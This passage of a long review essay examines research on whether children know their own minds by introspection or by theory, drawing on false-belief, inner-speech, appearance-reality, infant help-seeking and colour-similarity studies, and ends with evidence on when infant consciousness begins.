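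A second study, which gave 43 children some practice questions first, had similar results. Across the two studies, the odds of passing for the doll were about a third of the odds of passing for oneself, a much larger difference than any in Sobel's analyses. Gonzales, Fabricius and Kupfer (2018), in *Introspection Plays an Early Role in Children's Explicit Theory of Mind Development*, then tested 236 children on seeing as well as knowing. Children could report their own seeing ten months earlier than their own knowing, and they could correctly attribute each state to someone else seven months after they could report it in themselves.

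Two-year-olds could already report their own seeing, though such reports again say nothing about how things looked to them.

A child could also pass the self version without attending to her own mind. Asked whether she knows what is in the box, she might just try to say what is in it, then answer yes if something like "a key" comes to mind and no if nothing does. Some children in the first study did answer "a key", and Gonzales counted this as correct if they also said no to the second box. This method doesn't work for the doll, because the child hasn't seen into the doll's boxes. So the seven-month gap could exist because children have an easy way to answer questions about their own knowledge, even if they don't observe a state of knowing.

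The same children made a mistake that is hard to reconcile with direct access. Gonzales asked them to guess which of two boxes held a penny. In one round both boxes did, so the guess was bound to be right, and in the next round neither did. After opening the box, the experimenter asked whether the child had known where the penny was when she picked. The correct answer was no both times. Only 6% of three-year-olds said no both times, while 66% said they had known after a right guess and had not known after a wrong one. About 40% of the older children made the same mistake. Children of all ages usually judged a doll's guesses this way too.

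The children seem to have used a rule that people who get things right must have known, and applied it to themselves even though they had been guessing a moment before. Gonzales concluded that preschoolers both introspect and theorise. The evidence for theorising is less clear than this suggests, since several children answered the self version by pointing to where the penny must be. In the second study, he instead asked children to predict whether they or the doll would look in the right box. Most said yes whether or not the person knew, possibly because they misunderstood the question.

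### The monitoring mechanism

Nichols and Stich argued in 2004 that the theory-theory has a problem that doesn't depend on evidence from children, because none of its three versions explains well how adults know their own minds. They called the version that relies only on behaviour and memories "the crazy version", and illustrated it with an old joke in which one behaviourist greets another with "You're fine. How am I?" They called the version that adds private evidence, such as Gopnik's Cartesian buzz, under-described.

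In the remaining version, the theory of mind has access to the beliefs and desires themselves. Nichols and Stich objected that the theory would then serve little purpose, because if some part of the mind already has access to the belief that it is raining, nothing needs to be inferred.

Their alternative is a monitoring mechanism that does very little. They picture the mind as containing a Belief Box and a Desire Box, by which they mean only that beliefs behave in one way and desires in another. To produce the knowledge that one believes it is raining, the mechanism does the following:

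1. It copies the representation "it is raining" from the Belief Box.
2. It places the copy in the frame "I believe that ___".
3. It puts the result back in the Belief Box as a new belief.

The same procedure works for desires and intentions with a different frame. Nichols and Stich suppose that the mechanism is innate and starts working long before the theory of mind is complete. It only detects states, and people still need the theory of mind to explain those states or predict what they will lead to, so on this account they can be badly wrong about why they did something.

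A two-year-old with such a mechanism could conclude so little from "I believe that it is raining" that she might not really be thinking about belief. Nichols and Stich are willing to say that she thinks "I *bel* that it is raining", where "bel" is a placeholder that becomes the concept of belief as her theory of mind develops. Their proposal therefore competes with the process claim but leaves the concept claim open.

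Copying may not work for perceptual experiences. Someone who looks into a quarry comes to believe that there are rocks below, but she can also come to believe that she sees rocks, or that a toy rock looks like a real one. Nichols and Stich doubted that the felt character of perception consists entirely of representations that a mechanism could copy into a sentence. They tentatively proposed a separate Percept Box and additional mechanisms that produce beliefs about experiences. They were much less confident about this process and admitted that they had no idea how to describe it in more detail. Their theory is therefore vaguest about phenomenal consciousness, where direct access seems most obvious.

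### Whether the parallels hold up

Nichols and Stich then went through the parallels that Gopnik and Meltzoff had listed in 1994 and added some comparisons of their own.

| What children report | About themselves | About someone else | Which account it favours, according to Nichols and Stich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a person sees an object | Early | Early | Neither |
| How a person came to know something | About four | About four | Neither, because this is reasoning and not detecting |
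| Desires | 60–70% of three-year-olds correct | Similar scores on a very different task | Neither |
| False beliefs | Better with a reminder | No better with a reminder | Monitoring |
| Pretending and imagining | Over 80% of three-year-olds correct | 10% correct on one task | Monitoring |
| Which way up a picture looks | 75% of three-year-olds correct | 33–50% correct | Monitoring |
| Knowing or not knowing | Better | Worse | Monitoring |

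Tim German and Alan Leslie provided the evidence about reminders. In their experiment, a child hid a biscuit, went behind a screen while it was moved, and then looked for it in the wrong place. Some children then watched a video of their own search, while others watched a different child do the same. Those who saw themselves were much more likely to say that the searcher had held a false belief. Nichols and Stich needed a result like this because, on their account, a three-year-old who says she always thought there were pencils in the box has a correct memory from the monitoring mechanism, but a wrong conclusion from her theory of mind overrides it. They admitted that this explanation would look like an excuse without independent evidence. The evidence is not very secure, since other researchers who showed children videos of their own mistakes got mixed results.

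Several of the other comparisons are uneven. In the picture task, a child saw a drawing of a turtle, changed seats with the experimenter, and then only had to remember how the turtle had looked from her old seat. In the version about another person, she had to work out how it looked from a seat where she had never sat. The 10% figure for pretending comes from a study in which three-year-olds watched television characters sit on a bench and pretend to be on an aeroplane. Asked what the characters were thinking about, 90% said the bench. That question is harder than saying which of two things one has just imagined, and Nichols and Stich acknowledged that the tasks did not match exactly. Of the comparisons that favour Nichols and Stich, the one between knowing and not knowing is the best matched, and Gonzales and colleagues have since strengthened it.

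A theory-theorist can reply that children may use the same theory to reason about themselves and others but have more evidence about themselves. In the same way, a doctor will do better with a patient she has examined than with one she has only read a letter about, though she uses the same medical knowledge for both.

This is a good reply to the turtle and the biscuit, where the child had seen or done something herself, but it is less convincing for the boxes. The child knew that the doll had looked into one box as surely as she knew that she had looked into one herself, and the experimenter reminded her of it. Any extra evidence she had about herself must therefore have come from inside her own mind. The theory-theorist could say that the answer came to mind and the child inferred from this that she knew. That would be a real inference from a definite piece of private evidence, which is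 more than the Cartesian buzz provides. But the theory-theorist would then be conceding that children are aware of something in their own minds without having inferred it.

The theory-theorist's better argument comes from children's errors. If children reported their beliefs through a mechanism that simply copies them, a child who had only guessed where the penny was should not say that she knew. Nichols and Stich can answer that the child's theory of mind sometimes overrides the mechanism. But an account that allows correct reports from the mechanism and false ones from the theory will fit almost any result. They said that their account predicts early self-knowledge but no particular relation between self-knowledge and knowledge of others.

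Researchers still disagree about whether children understand their own minds or other people's first. *Self-Consciousness as a Construction All the Way Down* (2024) defends the view that children first theorise about other people and later apply those skills to themselves, under pressure from adults and other children. Symeonidou, Doherty and Ross (2025) discuss Deanna Kuhn's opposite proposal from 2000, that the ability to reflect on one's own mental processes may be a foundation for theory of mind. The results on seeing and knowing are easier to reconcile with Kuhn's order, at least for those two states.

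### The older children's reversal

Neither side predicted that four-year-olds would do slightly better on other people's false beliefs than on their own. Sobel suggests that the self question becomes a memory test, because a child who understands that her belief has changed has to recall the old one, and what she now knows interferes. He cites Daniel Bernstein and colleagues, who found that children with more hindsight bias did worse on sets of false-belief tasks that included self questions, but not on sets that asked only about others. Four-year-olds also tended to show more of this bias than three- or five-year-olds, though some of those differences were not significant. Sobel suggests as an alternative that children of this age may start paying more attention to what other people think.

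The reversal is hard for the theory-theory to explain. A four-year-old who says that her absent friend will expect crayons can reason that the friend hasn't looked inside and that crayon boxes usually hold crayons. She could use the same reasoning to work out what she herself had expected before she looked. If she used one theory for both questions, she should do equally well on them. Some children evidently answer correctly about the friend but not about themselves, which suggests that they are trying to remember their own belief instead of working it out.

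If the self question tests memory at four, it presumably tests memory at three too, since the wording and the delay are the same. The three-year-olds' small advantage is then weak evidence that they have direct access to their own beliefs. Paul Harris has proposed a more limited kind of access, covering only beliefs that a person still holds. Once a belief turns out to be mistaken, the person has to reconstruct it. This would explain why a child of three and a half can often say whether she knows what is in a box, yet cannot say what she thought was in it ten seconds ago.

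## What children say about thoughts, inner speech and appearances

Beliefs have no obvious feel, so children's mistakes about them may be weak evidence of how people know their experiences. Passing thoughts, silent speech and the way things look are closer to phenomenal consciousness. Between the early 1980s and 2001, the psychologists John Flavell, Frances Green and Eleanor Flavell asked children about all three and found that even five-year-olds know little about some of them.

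### Thoughts

Adults assume that anyone who is awake has something on their mind. Flavell, Green and Flavell (1993) tested whether children assume this too by asking them about a person who was sitting quietly, waiting. Older participants consistently credited the person with some mental activity. Flavell (1999), reviewing the field in *Cognitive Development*, reports that preschoolers did not. They also did not assume that something must be going on in the mind of a person they knew was reading, listening or talking to someone.

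A narrow understanding of the word "thinking" can't fully explain the children's answers. They might reserve the word for hard thinking, as in "think before you answer", but they also failed to say that the person's mind was "doing something". According to Flavell, preschoolers know that thoughts are in the head and can be about things that are absent or don't exist. They can also tell that another person is thinking if the signs are clear enough. But they don't seem to know that thoughts keep coming even when a person isn't trying to think.

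Flavell, Green and colleagues (1995), in *Young Children's Knowledge about Thinking*, gave children something striking to think about and asked them a little later what they had been thinking. Preschoolers were very poor at saying what they had just been thinking about, or even that they had been thinking at all, although the researchers had tried to make this extremely easy. Flavell describes the same difficulties in children's answers about themselves and about other people, which is what the theory-theory predicts. He found the theory-theorists more persuasive than their rivals so far, but thought it likely that people also have some introspective ability and use it to work out what others are thinking.

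Gopnik and Slaughter found that most three-year-olds could say which of two things they had thought of first, which is hard to reconcile with these failures. But the children could have answered by remembering what the experimenter had told them to think of.

Their success with pretence is also hard to interpret. Angeline Lillard showed children a doll called Moe, who knew nothing about rabbits but was hopping like one. Most four-year-olds, and many five-year-olds, said that Moe was pretending to be a rabbit. If children understand pretending mainly as a way of acting, a child who remembers pretending that a glass held orange juice may be remembering what she did rather than what was in her mind. But Flavell notes that other studies suggest preschoolers have a more mental notion of pretence than Lillard's task revealed.

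### Inner speech, sleep and feelings

Inner speech is silent talking to oneself, as when someone repeats a phone number in her head. In studies published in 1997, Flavell's group found that preschoolers were largely unaware of their own inner speech and might not even know that speech can be silent. Among other things, the group asked whether a person can "talk to himself up in his head". By six or seven, children seem to find this question easy. *Inner versus Overt Speech Production* asked 29 German first-graders this question and whether they did this themselves, and none needed any training in the idea.

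A four-year-old who says she doesn't talk in her head may be right. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky proposed that children talk first to other people, then aloud to themselves, and only later silently to themselves. *Reconsidering intrapersonal communication through an interdisciplinary lens* describes evidence that fits this order. Children talk aloud to themselves more from about age three, then whisper or mouth the words, and begin to do it silently at around seven. The review *Inner Speech* offers two possible explanations of Flavell's results, either that young children are bad at introspection or that they do not yet have inner speech like an adult's.

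The same review suggests that children's inner experience may be less rich than adults'. It cites a nine-year-old boy who said that his mental image of a hole in his backyard, with toys in it, had taken a long time to form. This is weak evidence about other children's inner speech because it is one child's report of a mental image.

In work published in 1999, the Flavells and Green asked children and adults whether people who are deeply asleep and not dreaming know that they are asleep. Sixty-one percent of five-year-olds said that they do, compared with 39% of seven-year-olds, 28% of eight-year-olds and 11% of adults. Young children thus overestimate the mental activity of sleeping people, although they underestimate that of waking people. A general tendency to answer yes, or to answer no, would not produce both errors. Flavell took both errors as evidence that young children have no clear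 idea of what it is like to be conscious as opposed to unconscious.

The sleep result has another possible explanation. When children in Gonzales's study correctly guessed where a penny was, they usually said that they had known. A child who equates knowing with being right might say that a sleeper knows she is asleep just because she is asleep, even if the child has no view about what sleep is like.

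The group's 2001 paper, *Development of Children's Understanding of Connections Between Thinking and Feeling*, reported two studies. If a girl who is playing happily suddenly looks sad, though nothing around her has changed, an adult would guess that she had thought of something sad. Eight-year-olds, like adults, explained such changes by a thought, but five-year-olds seldom did. The five-year-olds also tended not to realise that a sad person is probably thinking sad thoughts, or that people may be able to cheer themselves up by thinking of something happy.

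Yet children talk about feelings much earlier. Words such as "happy" and "scared" appear late in the second year, and Flavell quotes a two-year-old who said, "Santa will be happy if I pee in the potty". He is certain that young preschoolers understand emotions as experiences, distinct from the smiling or hitting that emotions cause. Children therefore seem to grasp the idea of a feeling years before the idea of a continuous stream of thoughts.

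This gradual development fits the concept claim, but it is also consistent with children learning each concept by attending to the state itself, since fear is much harder to overlook than an idle thought.

### The sponge that looks like a rock

To judge that a stick half under water looks bent but is straight, a person has to distinguish how the stick looks from how it is. A child who could not make this distinction might have the same visual experience, but she would treat it only as information about the stick. Having the concept of experience seems to require at least understanding the difference between "it looks so to me" and "it is so".

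Sellars thought that people must learn to say how things are before they can say how things look. On his account, someone who says that a tie looks green is partly declining to claim that it is green, and she cannot decline to make a claim that she doesn't understand. If he was right, children should talk about the colours of things before they talk about apparent colours.

In 1983, Flavell, Flavell and Green introduced the best-known test of whether children distinguish appearance from reality. Moll and Tomasello (2011) describe it in *Three-Year-Olds Understand Appearance and Reality*. The experimenter shows a child what seems to be a rock and lets her handle it, so she finds out it is a sponge. The experimenter then asks what it looks like and what it really and truly is. Most children between four and five say it looks like a rock but is really a sponge. The vast majority of three-year-olds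 say it is a sponge and looks like a sponge.

Older children know that the object is a sponge and still say that it looks like a rock. This counts against the possibility that three-year-olds answer differently because the object looks spongier to anyone who knows what it is, much as Hanson's physicist sees an X-ray tube where a child sees a lamp bulb.

Three-year-olds tend to give the same answer when asked how something looks and how it really is, but sometimes they give the appearance and sometimes the reality. When an experimenter puts a glass of milk behind a red filter, they insist that it looks like milk, not fruit punch, and say that it really is milk. But when asked about its colour, they tend to say that it looks red and really is red. A child who calls the milk red has evidently registered how it looks, but doesn't treat the redness as a mere appearance.

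### Whether the wording misleads them

The phrase "looks like" is ambiguous. A parent who points at a cow and asks "What does that look like?" wants to know what the animal is. Hansen and Markman argued in 2005 that three-year-olds may understand the experimenter's question this way. Preschoolers did significantly better when the researchers made clear, through the earlier conversation or nonverbally, that they were contrasting looks with reality. In 1997 Rice and colleagues found that children between three and three and a half also improved when a real rock and an ordinary sponge lay on the table in front of them. But Marjorie Taylor and Barbara Hort had earlier tried to teach three-year-olds the meaning of the two questions through extensive play, and found that this did not easily correct their errors.

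Moll and Tomasello tested whether children understand the distinction between appearance and reality but cannot apply both to one object. In their first study, 24 children with an average age of 38 months saw pairs of objects, such as a chocolate bar and an eraser that looked like one. The experimenter showed them what each object was for without naming it, then asked them to point to "the real, true chocolate" or to the thing that "only looks like chocolate". The children chose correctly 69% of the time when she asked for the real thing and 62% when she asked for the lookalike. Both scores were slightly better than chance.

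In the second study, the experimenter held up the chocolate-like eraser and asked 24 other children of the same age what it looked like and what it really was. They could answer by pointing to a real chocolate bar or to an ordinary eraser. This time they were right about its appearance 64% of the time but about what it really was only 34% of the time, so they pointed to the chocolate bar about equally often whichever question they heard.

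The children only had to point, so their trouble was not in producing the words. Moll and Tomasello concluded that three-year-olds can regard an object in one way but cannot "confront" that view with another at the same time. They think the same limitation explains failures on false-belief tasks and on a task that requires giving one thing two names. If so, the difficulty is not specific to understanding the mind or experience, since it also keeps a child from accepting that one animal is both a dog and a puppy.

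Success is equally hard to interpret. A three-year-old who picks out the thing that only looks like chocolate may understand "only looks like" to mean "fake". Even an older child who says that the sponge looks like a rock might be thinking about the sponge rather than her experience of it, because resembling a rock is a fact about the sponge that a photograph would also record. Sapp and colleagues asked three-and-a-half-year-olds which object to photograph to get a picture of a rock. The children did very well, but Moll and Tomasello point out that the alternatives were things like a cup and an apple, so the children could answer without distinguishing appearance from reality.

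Studies with colour filters come closer to experience, because they test whether children understand how a thing looks *to someone*. Moll and Meltzoff (2011) placed two blue objects so that an adult saw one through a yellow filter, which made it look green to her. When she asked for the green one, children of 36 months knew which she meant, although both objects looked blue to them. But in *Taking Versus Confronting Visual Perspectives in Preschool Children*, Moll, Meltzoff and colleagues (2012) found that children younger than four and a half could not show, by pointing to a blue or a green sample, both how an object looked to them and how it looked to the adult.

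This is the closest any of these tasks comes to testing the contrast between "it looks so to me" and "it looks so to you". Children seem to grasp that contrast explicitly at about the age when they pass false-belief tasks, well after they can say whether they see something. The delay supports the idea that they have to acquire the concept of an appearance, but it does not show that they acquire it from a theory. Nothing in these studies suggests that colours look different to children once they have the concept.

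### Children who do better

Children may fail Flavell's questions because they have no concept of a stream of experience. Or they may be aware of their thoughts but misunderstand the questions, forget too quickly, or lack the words to answer. If so, they should report their thoughts better when asked different questions.

In *Metamemory for involuntary autobiographical memories and semantic mind‐pops*, Kvavilashvili and Ford (2022) asked 107 children aged five, seven and nine, and 37 undergraduates, about memories that come to mind without any attempt to recall them. The interviewer first gave examples, such as seeing one thing and being reminded of another, and then asked participants whether this ever happened to them. Of the five-year-olds, 77% said it did, as did 97% of the undergraduates. One five-year-old explained, "When I see ice, it reminds me of when I went ice-skating". When asked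 whether words, images or tunes sometimes popped into their heads, 71% of the five-year-olds said yes. Hardly any participants of any age just repeated the interviewer's examples.

This looks much better than an earlier result of Flavell's, which Kvavilashvili and Ford cite. In his task, children tried to have no thoughts for a while, and only 30% of five-year-olds could describe a thought that had come to them anyway. But it is easy to say yes to an interviewer, and only 13 of the 35 five-year-olds (37%) described both a memory from their own lives and how it had come back to them, compared with 26 of the 37 adults. By this stricter measure, the two studies' results are roughly similar, and a substantial minority of five-year-olds can describe thoughts they didn't try to have.

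In the same interviews, 94% of the adults who reported words, images or tunes popping into their heads suggested a reason why this happens, but only 20% of the five-year-olds who reported them did. So a child can report an event in her mind without being able to explain it. This counts against the view that such reports need a well-developed theory of mind, though a child might still need just enough theory to classify the event as remembering.

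Flavell mentioned one exception to his generally bleak findings, a 1998 study by David Estes of mental rotation, which is turning an object around in the imagination. Four-year-olds, six-year-olds and adults played a computer game in which they compared human figures, some of which they had to turn mentally. Estes then asked them how they had found the answer. Cole (1999) reports some of the replies in *more on metacognition*. A six-year-old said, "I turn this one around in my mind". Adults gave much the same account, using words such as "rotate" and "invert". A four-year-old said that their brain had eyes, that things came from the screen into the head, and that "my noodle turns it around".

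These children were describing something that no onlooker could see and that adults seldom discuss with them. Their descriptions are good evidence against Piaget's view (from about 1928, according to Cole) that children seem to do no introspection until they are seven. But the four-year-old's answer mixes a plausible report of turning something with the child's own theory that the brain has eyes. Estes argued that children start talking this way too early for introspective talk to be a social construction. Cole was unconvinced, with some reason, since a four-year-old has already had a couple of years of conversation about what people see, want and think.

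Estes's game may have helped because it gave the children a definite task and a correct answer to explain. Someone waiting for a bus has no such reason to keep track of her thoughts. Adults who have been daydreaming often cannot say what they were thinking a minute ago either, but they assume they were thinking something, which young children apparently do not.

### Telling an unnoticed thought from an absent one

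To find out whether a child overlooked a thought or never had it, researchers need evidence of the thought other than her report. Mental rotation tasks can provide it. The further one picture is turned relative to another, the longer adults take to decide whether the two match, as though they were turning a mental image at a steady speed. If a child's response times show this pattern but she denies turning anything in her mind, she probably failed to notice or remember doing so. If her times don't show the pattern, she may have had no rotation to report.

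The second possibility is plausible for four-year-olds. Wimmer, Robinson and Doherty tested 102 children and adults and found that the abilities to rotate and scan mental images develop between the ages of four and six. So a four-year-old who cannot describe rotating a figure is not necessarily a poor introspector.

Inner speech is harder to check. People who silently repeat the names of pictures tend to confuse names that sound alike, so a child who makes these mistakes is probably talking in her head, even if she denies it. But Vissers, Tomas and Law (2020), in *The Emergence of Inner Speech and Its Measurement in Atypically Developing Children*, warn that the behavioural tasks are demanding for children and that age limits restrict the use of brain recordings. The German study of first-graders did record brain activity while children named pictures silently, but all of those children already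 knew about inner speech. Testing younger children who say they have none would be more informative.

If there is independent evidence that a child had a thought, researchers can vary how they ask about it. A child who answers correctly when asked immediately but not when asked half a minute later has forgotten. If she can pick out a picture of what she was thinking about but cannot describe it, she probably lacks the words. If she fails no matter how or when researchers ask, she may not have noticed the thought, or may lack the concept needed to classify it.

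Response times can show that a child mentally rotated a figure, but even a perfect experiment of this sort could not show that she experienced the rotation. A child who shows the response-time pattern but reports no rotation may have had an experience she failed to notice, or she may have solved the problem without any such experience. Deciding between these explanations requires a view on whether someone can have an experience without being aware of it, and theories of consciousness differ on that.

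## Tests of children's awareness that need no description of it

Some psychologists set tasks in which children can use awareness of their own minds without describing it. If a baby who doesn't yet understand the word "know" behaves differently when she has forgotten something, she has apparently registered a fact about her own mind without using a theory. If red looks closer to orange than to green to three-year-olds, as it does to adults, then children's experience of colour has a structure before they can explain what an appearance is.

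In *The embodied self-awareness of the infant*, Zahavi (2004) asked whether research on infants challenges the theory-theorists' view that self-awareness requires a theory of mind. The answer depends partly on what counts as self-awareness, since an infant could see red, or be affected by a memory lapse, without being aware that she is in any mental state.

### Infants who ask for help

Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider (2016), in *Infants ask for help when they know they don't know*, tested 80 infants aged about 20 months. An experimenter hid a toy under one of two boxes, kept the boxes behind a curtain for 3 to 12 seconds, then asked the infant to point to the box with the toy. On some trials the experimenter hid the toy behind the curtain, so the infant could not know where it was. Half the infants had learned in two practice trials that if they looked at their parent, the parent would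 push the correct box forward. The other half had not learned this, and their parents did not help.

When infants who could ask for help chose to point, they were right 66% of the time, compared with 56% for infants who had not learned to ask and the 50% expected from guessing. Those who could ask did so more often when they had not seen the toy being hidden and after longer delays. Fourteen of the 40 never asked, and they were right no more often than the infants who had not learned to ask. Those who did ask were right 72% of the time when they pointed.

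The infants who could ask for help might have done better just because involving a parent made the game more exciting. Goupil and colleagues rejected this explanation because, as a share of all trials, these infants made fewer mistakes but gave no more correct answers. However, an infant who has no idea where the toy is will point to the correct box half the time, so asking for help instead should have lowered the share of correct answers. That share may have held steady because something else raised it, such as closer attention, or by chance, since each infant completed only about eight trials.

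Another possibility is that infants simply learn to avoid choices that seldom succeed. Goupil and colleagues replied that each infant had at most two trials at each level of difficulty and did not ask for help more often as the session went on. But infants may have learned this at home. *Growing Communicators*, a study of everyday interactions, found that toddlers sought information or help from their caregivers about five times an hour. The best evidence against this explanation is that infants in the other group, who presumably had similar experience at home, did not look at their parents more often on the harder trials. This also counts against the idea that infants automatically turn to a parent when no answer comes to mind.

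### Children who claim to know

Older children can say whether they know something, but they are sometimes surprisingly bad at judging it. In *Escape from metaignorance* (2012), Rohwer, Kloo and Perner studied this with the partial-exposure task. An experimenter shows a child two toys, such as a lion and a duck, and puts one in a box without letting her see which. When the experimenter asks whether she knows what is in the box, a young child tends to say yes. *Gestural and Prosodic Development Act as Sister Systems*, which reviews such studies, reports that three-year-olds can say whether they know when they have seen everything or nothing, but children struggle to report partial ignorance until school age.

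A four-year-old thus makes a mistake about her own ignorance that a 20-month-old seems to avoid. She may say yes just because an answer comes to mind, as the children in Gonzales's study could have done. *Developmental aspects of consciousness* (Perner and Dienes, 2002) describes this shortcut, which the philosopher Robert Gordon called an ascent routine. It usually works, but a child who has just seen a lion may think "the lion" and say that she knows, without considering that the answer could just as easily be the duck.

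Children may be more sensitive to their ignorance than their answers suggest. In *Young Children's Sensitivity to Their Own Ignorance in Informing Others*, Kim, Paulus and colleagues (2016) varied how much three- and four-year-olds knew about the contents of a box, then gave them a chance to tell someone else what was in it. The children tended to take their ignorance into account when deciding whether to inform the other person, but tended to overestimate their knowledge when asked about it directly. Their gestures of uncertainty also varied with how much they knew. In a study that followed 64 American children, a fifth had turned their palms up to show ignorance by 22 months, and almost half had by 42 months.

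This gap between what children do and what they say is some of the better evidence for the process claim. If a child's behaviour reflects her ignorance but she says that she knows, she is probably not basing her answer on whatever guides her behaviour. But she may just take "know" to mean having an answer to give. *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments* reports that even three-year-olds can acknowledge their ignorance if the experimenter asks appropriately. In one of its studies, a shrug did not count. The child had to say or shake her head to show that she didn't know, or offer a guess such as "Maybe the lion" and then say no when the experimenter asked whether she knew this. So the wording of the question may explain at least some of children's failures to acknowledge ignorance.

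### Whether infants represent their uncertainty

Goupil and colleagues concluded that infants monitor their own uncertainty and consciously experience it. They argued that the infants had communicated their uncertainty to their parents, and that people can generally communicate only what they are conscious of. But the infants may have communicated only that they wanted help. A crying baby can let her parents know that she is hungry without having thought about hunger.

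A less demanding interpretation is that the infants only responded to difficulty. A weak memory of where the toy went might make an infant slower to point and more likely to look at her parent. Goupil and colleagues note that bees, rats and monkeys also look for more information or put off a decision when they have too little, yet few people would conclude from this that a bee thinks about what it knows.

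Researchers have a similar dispute about how infants understand other people. Butterfill and Apperly (2013) argue in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind* that someone could track, within limits, what others see, know and believe without representing these states as such. An infant might likewise track her own ignorance by representing something simpler, such as that pointing probably won't get her the toy.

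Other studies of infants are ambiguous. *I don't know but I know who to ask* (Bazhydai, Westermann and Parise, 2020) reports that 12-month-olds seek information from knowledgeable adults. Gweon and Schulz found that when a toy failed to work, 16-month-olds asked for help more often if the evidence suggested that the problem was them and not the toy. These infants could apparently distinguish their own failures from the toy's, but being unable to work a toy is a lack of skill, which an infant could notice without thinking about her mind.

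If infants respond only to difficulty, they have made no judgements, so the result would not contradict the process claim, which is about judgements. It would not contradict the concept claim either. Theory-theorists could even welcome the result, because hesitation caused by a weak memory is more definite private evidence than Gopnik's Cartesian buzz.

Perhaps, though, the infants feel unsure without recognising the feeling as uncertainty. They would then have some direct awareness of their own minds before they had a theory. The concept claim would also be less plausible, since a child could later learn what "unsure" means by attending to the feeling. Sellars would have objected that she can't notice it as a particular kind of feeling until she has the concept.

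On the strongest interpretation, a 20-month-old thinks she doesn't know where the toy is. That would be a serious problem for the process claim, since theory-theorists would have to say that she infers this from a theory of mind she already has. Some nativists credit infants with one, but Gopnik's argument depends on children acquiring the relevant theory at about four. The concept claim could survive only if the theory that supplied the concept was innate or developed very early.

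The results so far can be explained as a response to difficulty alone. The infants did go beyond their training, since they had practised asking for help only when they had not seen the toy being hidden, but also asked when they had seen it hidden and apparently forgotten where it was. The evidence for awareness would be stronger if infants who had learned to ask for help when they forgot something also asked, without further practice, when a picture was too blurred to recognise. Forgetting and seeing a blurred picture have little in common except that both leave the infant unsure.

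### How alike colours look

Colour is a more typical example of conscious experience than uncertainty, which has at most a faint feel, and children can compare colours without describing how they look. Yusuke Moriguchi, Ryoichi Watanabe and colleagues used such comparisons in *Comparing color qualia structures through a similarity task in young children versus adults*, the study behind Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025). Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. Participants saw pairs drawn from nine colours on a touch panel and rated the similarity of each pair on a four-point scale. They were children aged three to twelve in Japan, children aged six to eight in China, and Japanese adults.

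Researchers can use such ratings to draw a map on which similar colours lie close together. The maps were much alike across ages and in both countries, even though children of different ages and cultures use colour words differently. Moriguchi and colleagues concluded that the structure of colour experience emerges early, with subtle changes as children grow. But only about half of the three-year-olds completed the task and gave reliable answers, and those who did may have been more mature than the rest.

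Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, showed that even the subtle changes may not be real. They replaced a fifth of the adults' ratings from the study with random answers to simulate three-year-olds, and a twentieth to simulate twelve-year-olds. This reproduced the apparent changes with age. Adults rate red and blue near one end of the scale, for example, so random answers can only move the average towards the middle. This strengthens the case that colours look much the same to children as to adults, because it suggests that the children differed mainly in how carefully they answered.

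Bosten and Franklin's more damaging criticism is that models of the basic colour signals early in the visual system can account well for maps of this kind, so the maps may reveal little about conscious experience specifically. The philosopher Keith Allen makes the related point in IAI's *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* that large language models can produce colour similarities that match those of people with normal vision, but it does not follow that they experience colour.

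Between three and five, children's understanding of appearances changes a great deal, while their judgements of colour similarity stay much the same. If we assume that the children experience colours, the study is therefore evidence against the idea that a theory of mind gives colour experience its structure. But a child who says that orange is like red is comparing coloured patches, not her experiences of them, so she doesn't need the concept of experience. The study doesn't show where children later get this concept.

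### When consciousness begins

Perner and Dienes asked when children become consciously aware of events in the world. As an example of taking in visual information without being conscious of it, they described people with blindsight, who say that they see nothing in part of their visual field but can point fairly accurately to things there. Since infants can't say what they are conscious of, Perner and Dienes looked for two kinds of indirect signs.

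Perner and Dienes first looked for activities that seem to require consciousness in adults. Between 13 and 15 months, infants begin to point out objects and check that an adult is looking, which adults never do absentmindedly. By 12 to 15 months, they can plan a new sequence of actions. At around 14 months, they commonly imitate something they saw the day before, such as an adult touching a box with his forehead to light it up. Patients with amnesia don't do this, which suggests that imitation after a delay requires conscious memory. But Perner and Dienes acknowledged that the patients may have been too embarrassed to play with the box unless they remembered seeing someone else do it. And even if infants need consciousness for these activities, they may have been conscious long before they could perform them.

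Perner and Dienes also relied on higher-order thought theory, which holds that a mental state is conscious only if the person is aware, or can become aware, of being in it. They argued that someone consciously aware of a pencil on the table is always aware of whether she is seeing it, feeling it or dreaming of it. This is plausible for adults, who have concepts of seeing and dreaming, but a baby might consciously see the pencil without being able to tell seeing from dreaming.

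On this theory, when a child becomes conscious depends on how much she has to understand about her mental states. If she can't think that she knows something until she understands where knowledge comes from, as theory-theorists hold, she becomes conscious at about four. If she only has to be able to mention her own states, she may become conscious between 15 and 24 months. The philosopher Peter Carruthers requires an understanding of how things seem, which also suggests an age of about four. Perner and Dienes found it "somewhat counterintuitive" that children might have no felt experience until then. They suggested that pretending might show enough understanding, as when Piaget's daughter, at 15 months, treated a blanket as her pillow and laughed. David Rosenthal's less demanding version of the theory would allow felt experience even in newborns.

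Perner and Dienes tentatively estimated that children become consciously aware at 12 to 15 months, give or take three months. The different lines of evidence agree on this age only if one makes certain theoretical choices, and Perner and Dienes treated the agreement as a reason for making them. The agreement therefore doesn't independently confirm the estimate.

Most researchers now favour a much earlier date. Until the 1980s, many doctors believed that newborns could not consciously feel pain, and surgeons operated on them without anaesthesia. *Infant Consciousness* (Passos-Ferreira, 2026) describes the evidence that has changed many experts' minds. Newborns' brains respond to a break in a complex pattern of tones much as conscious adults' brains do. Babies of three to five months show a slower version of the attentional blink, in which people miss the second of two images shown too close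 together. But babies younger than about six months don't show the usual effects of visual masking, in which one image keeps an adult from consciously seeing another. Some researchers take this as a sign that the brain's feedback loops for conscious vision are still immature. Passos-Ferreira considers none of this evidence decisive by itself.

In *A survey of views about infant consciousness*, Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers (2026) questioned 247 people who had registered for two conferences on consciousness. Three-quarters thought newborns are typically conscious, and only 6% thought consciousness first develops at around six months or later, but 49% put the beginning of *self*-consciousness that late. About a fifth of those registered responded, and fewer than a quarter of the respondents had written about infants, so the survey is only a rough guide to expert opinion.

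If the majority is right, babies can feel pain long before they have a concept of pain, and the feeling can't depend on a theory they acquire later. However, the survey defined consciousness as subjective experience, so anyone who said newborns are conscious was already assuming that subjective experience exists.

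## Surveys of what children and adults count as having experiences

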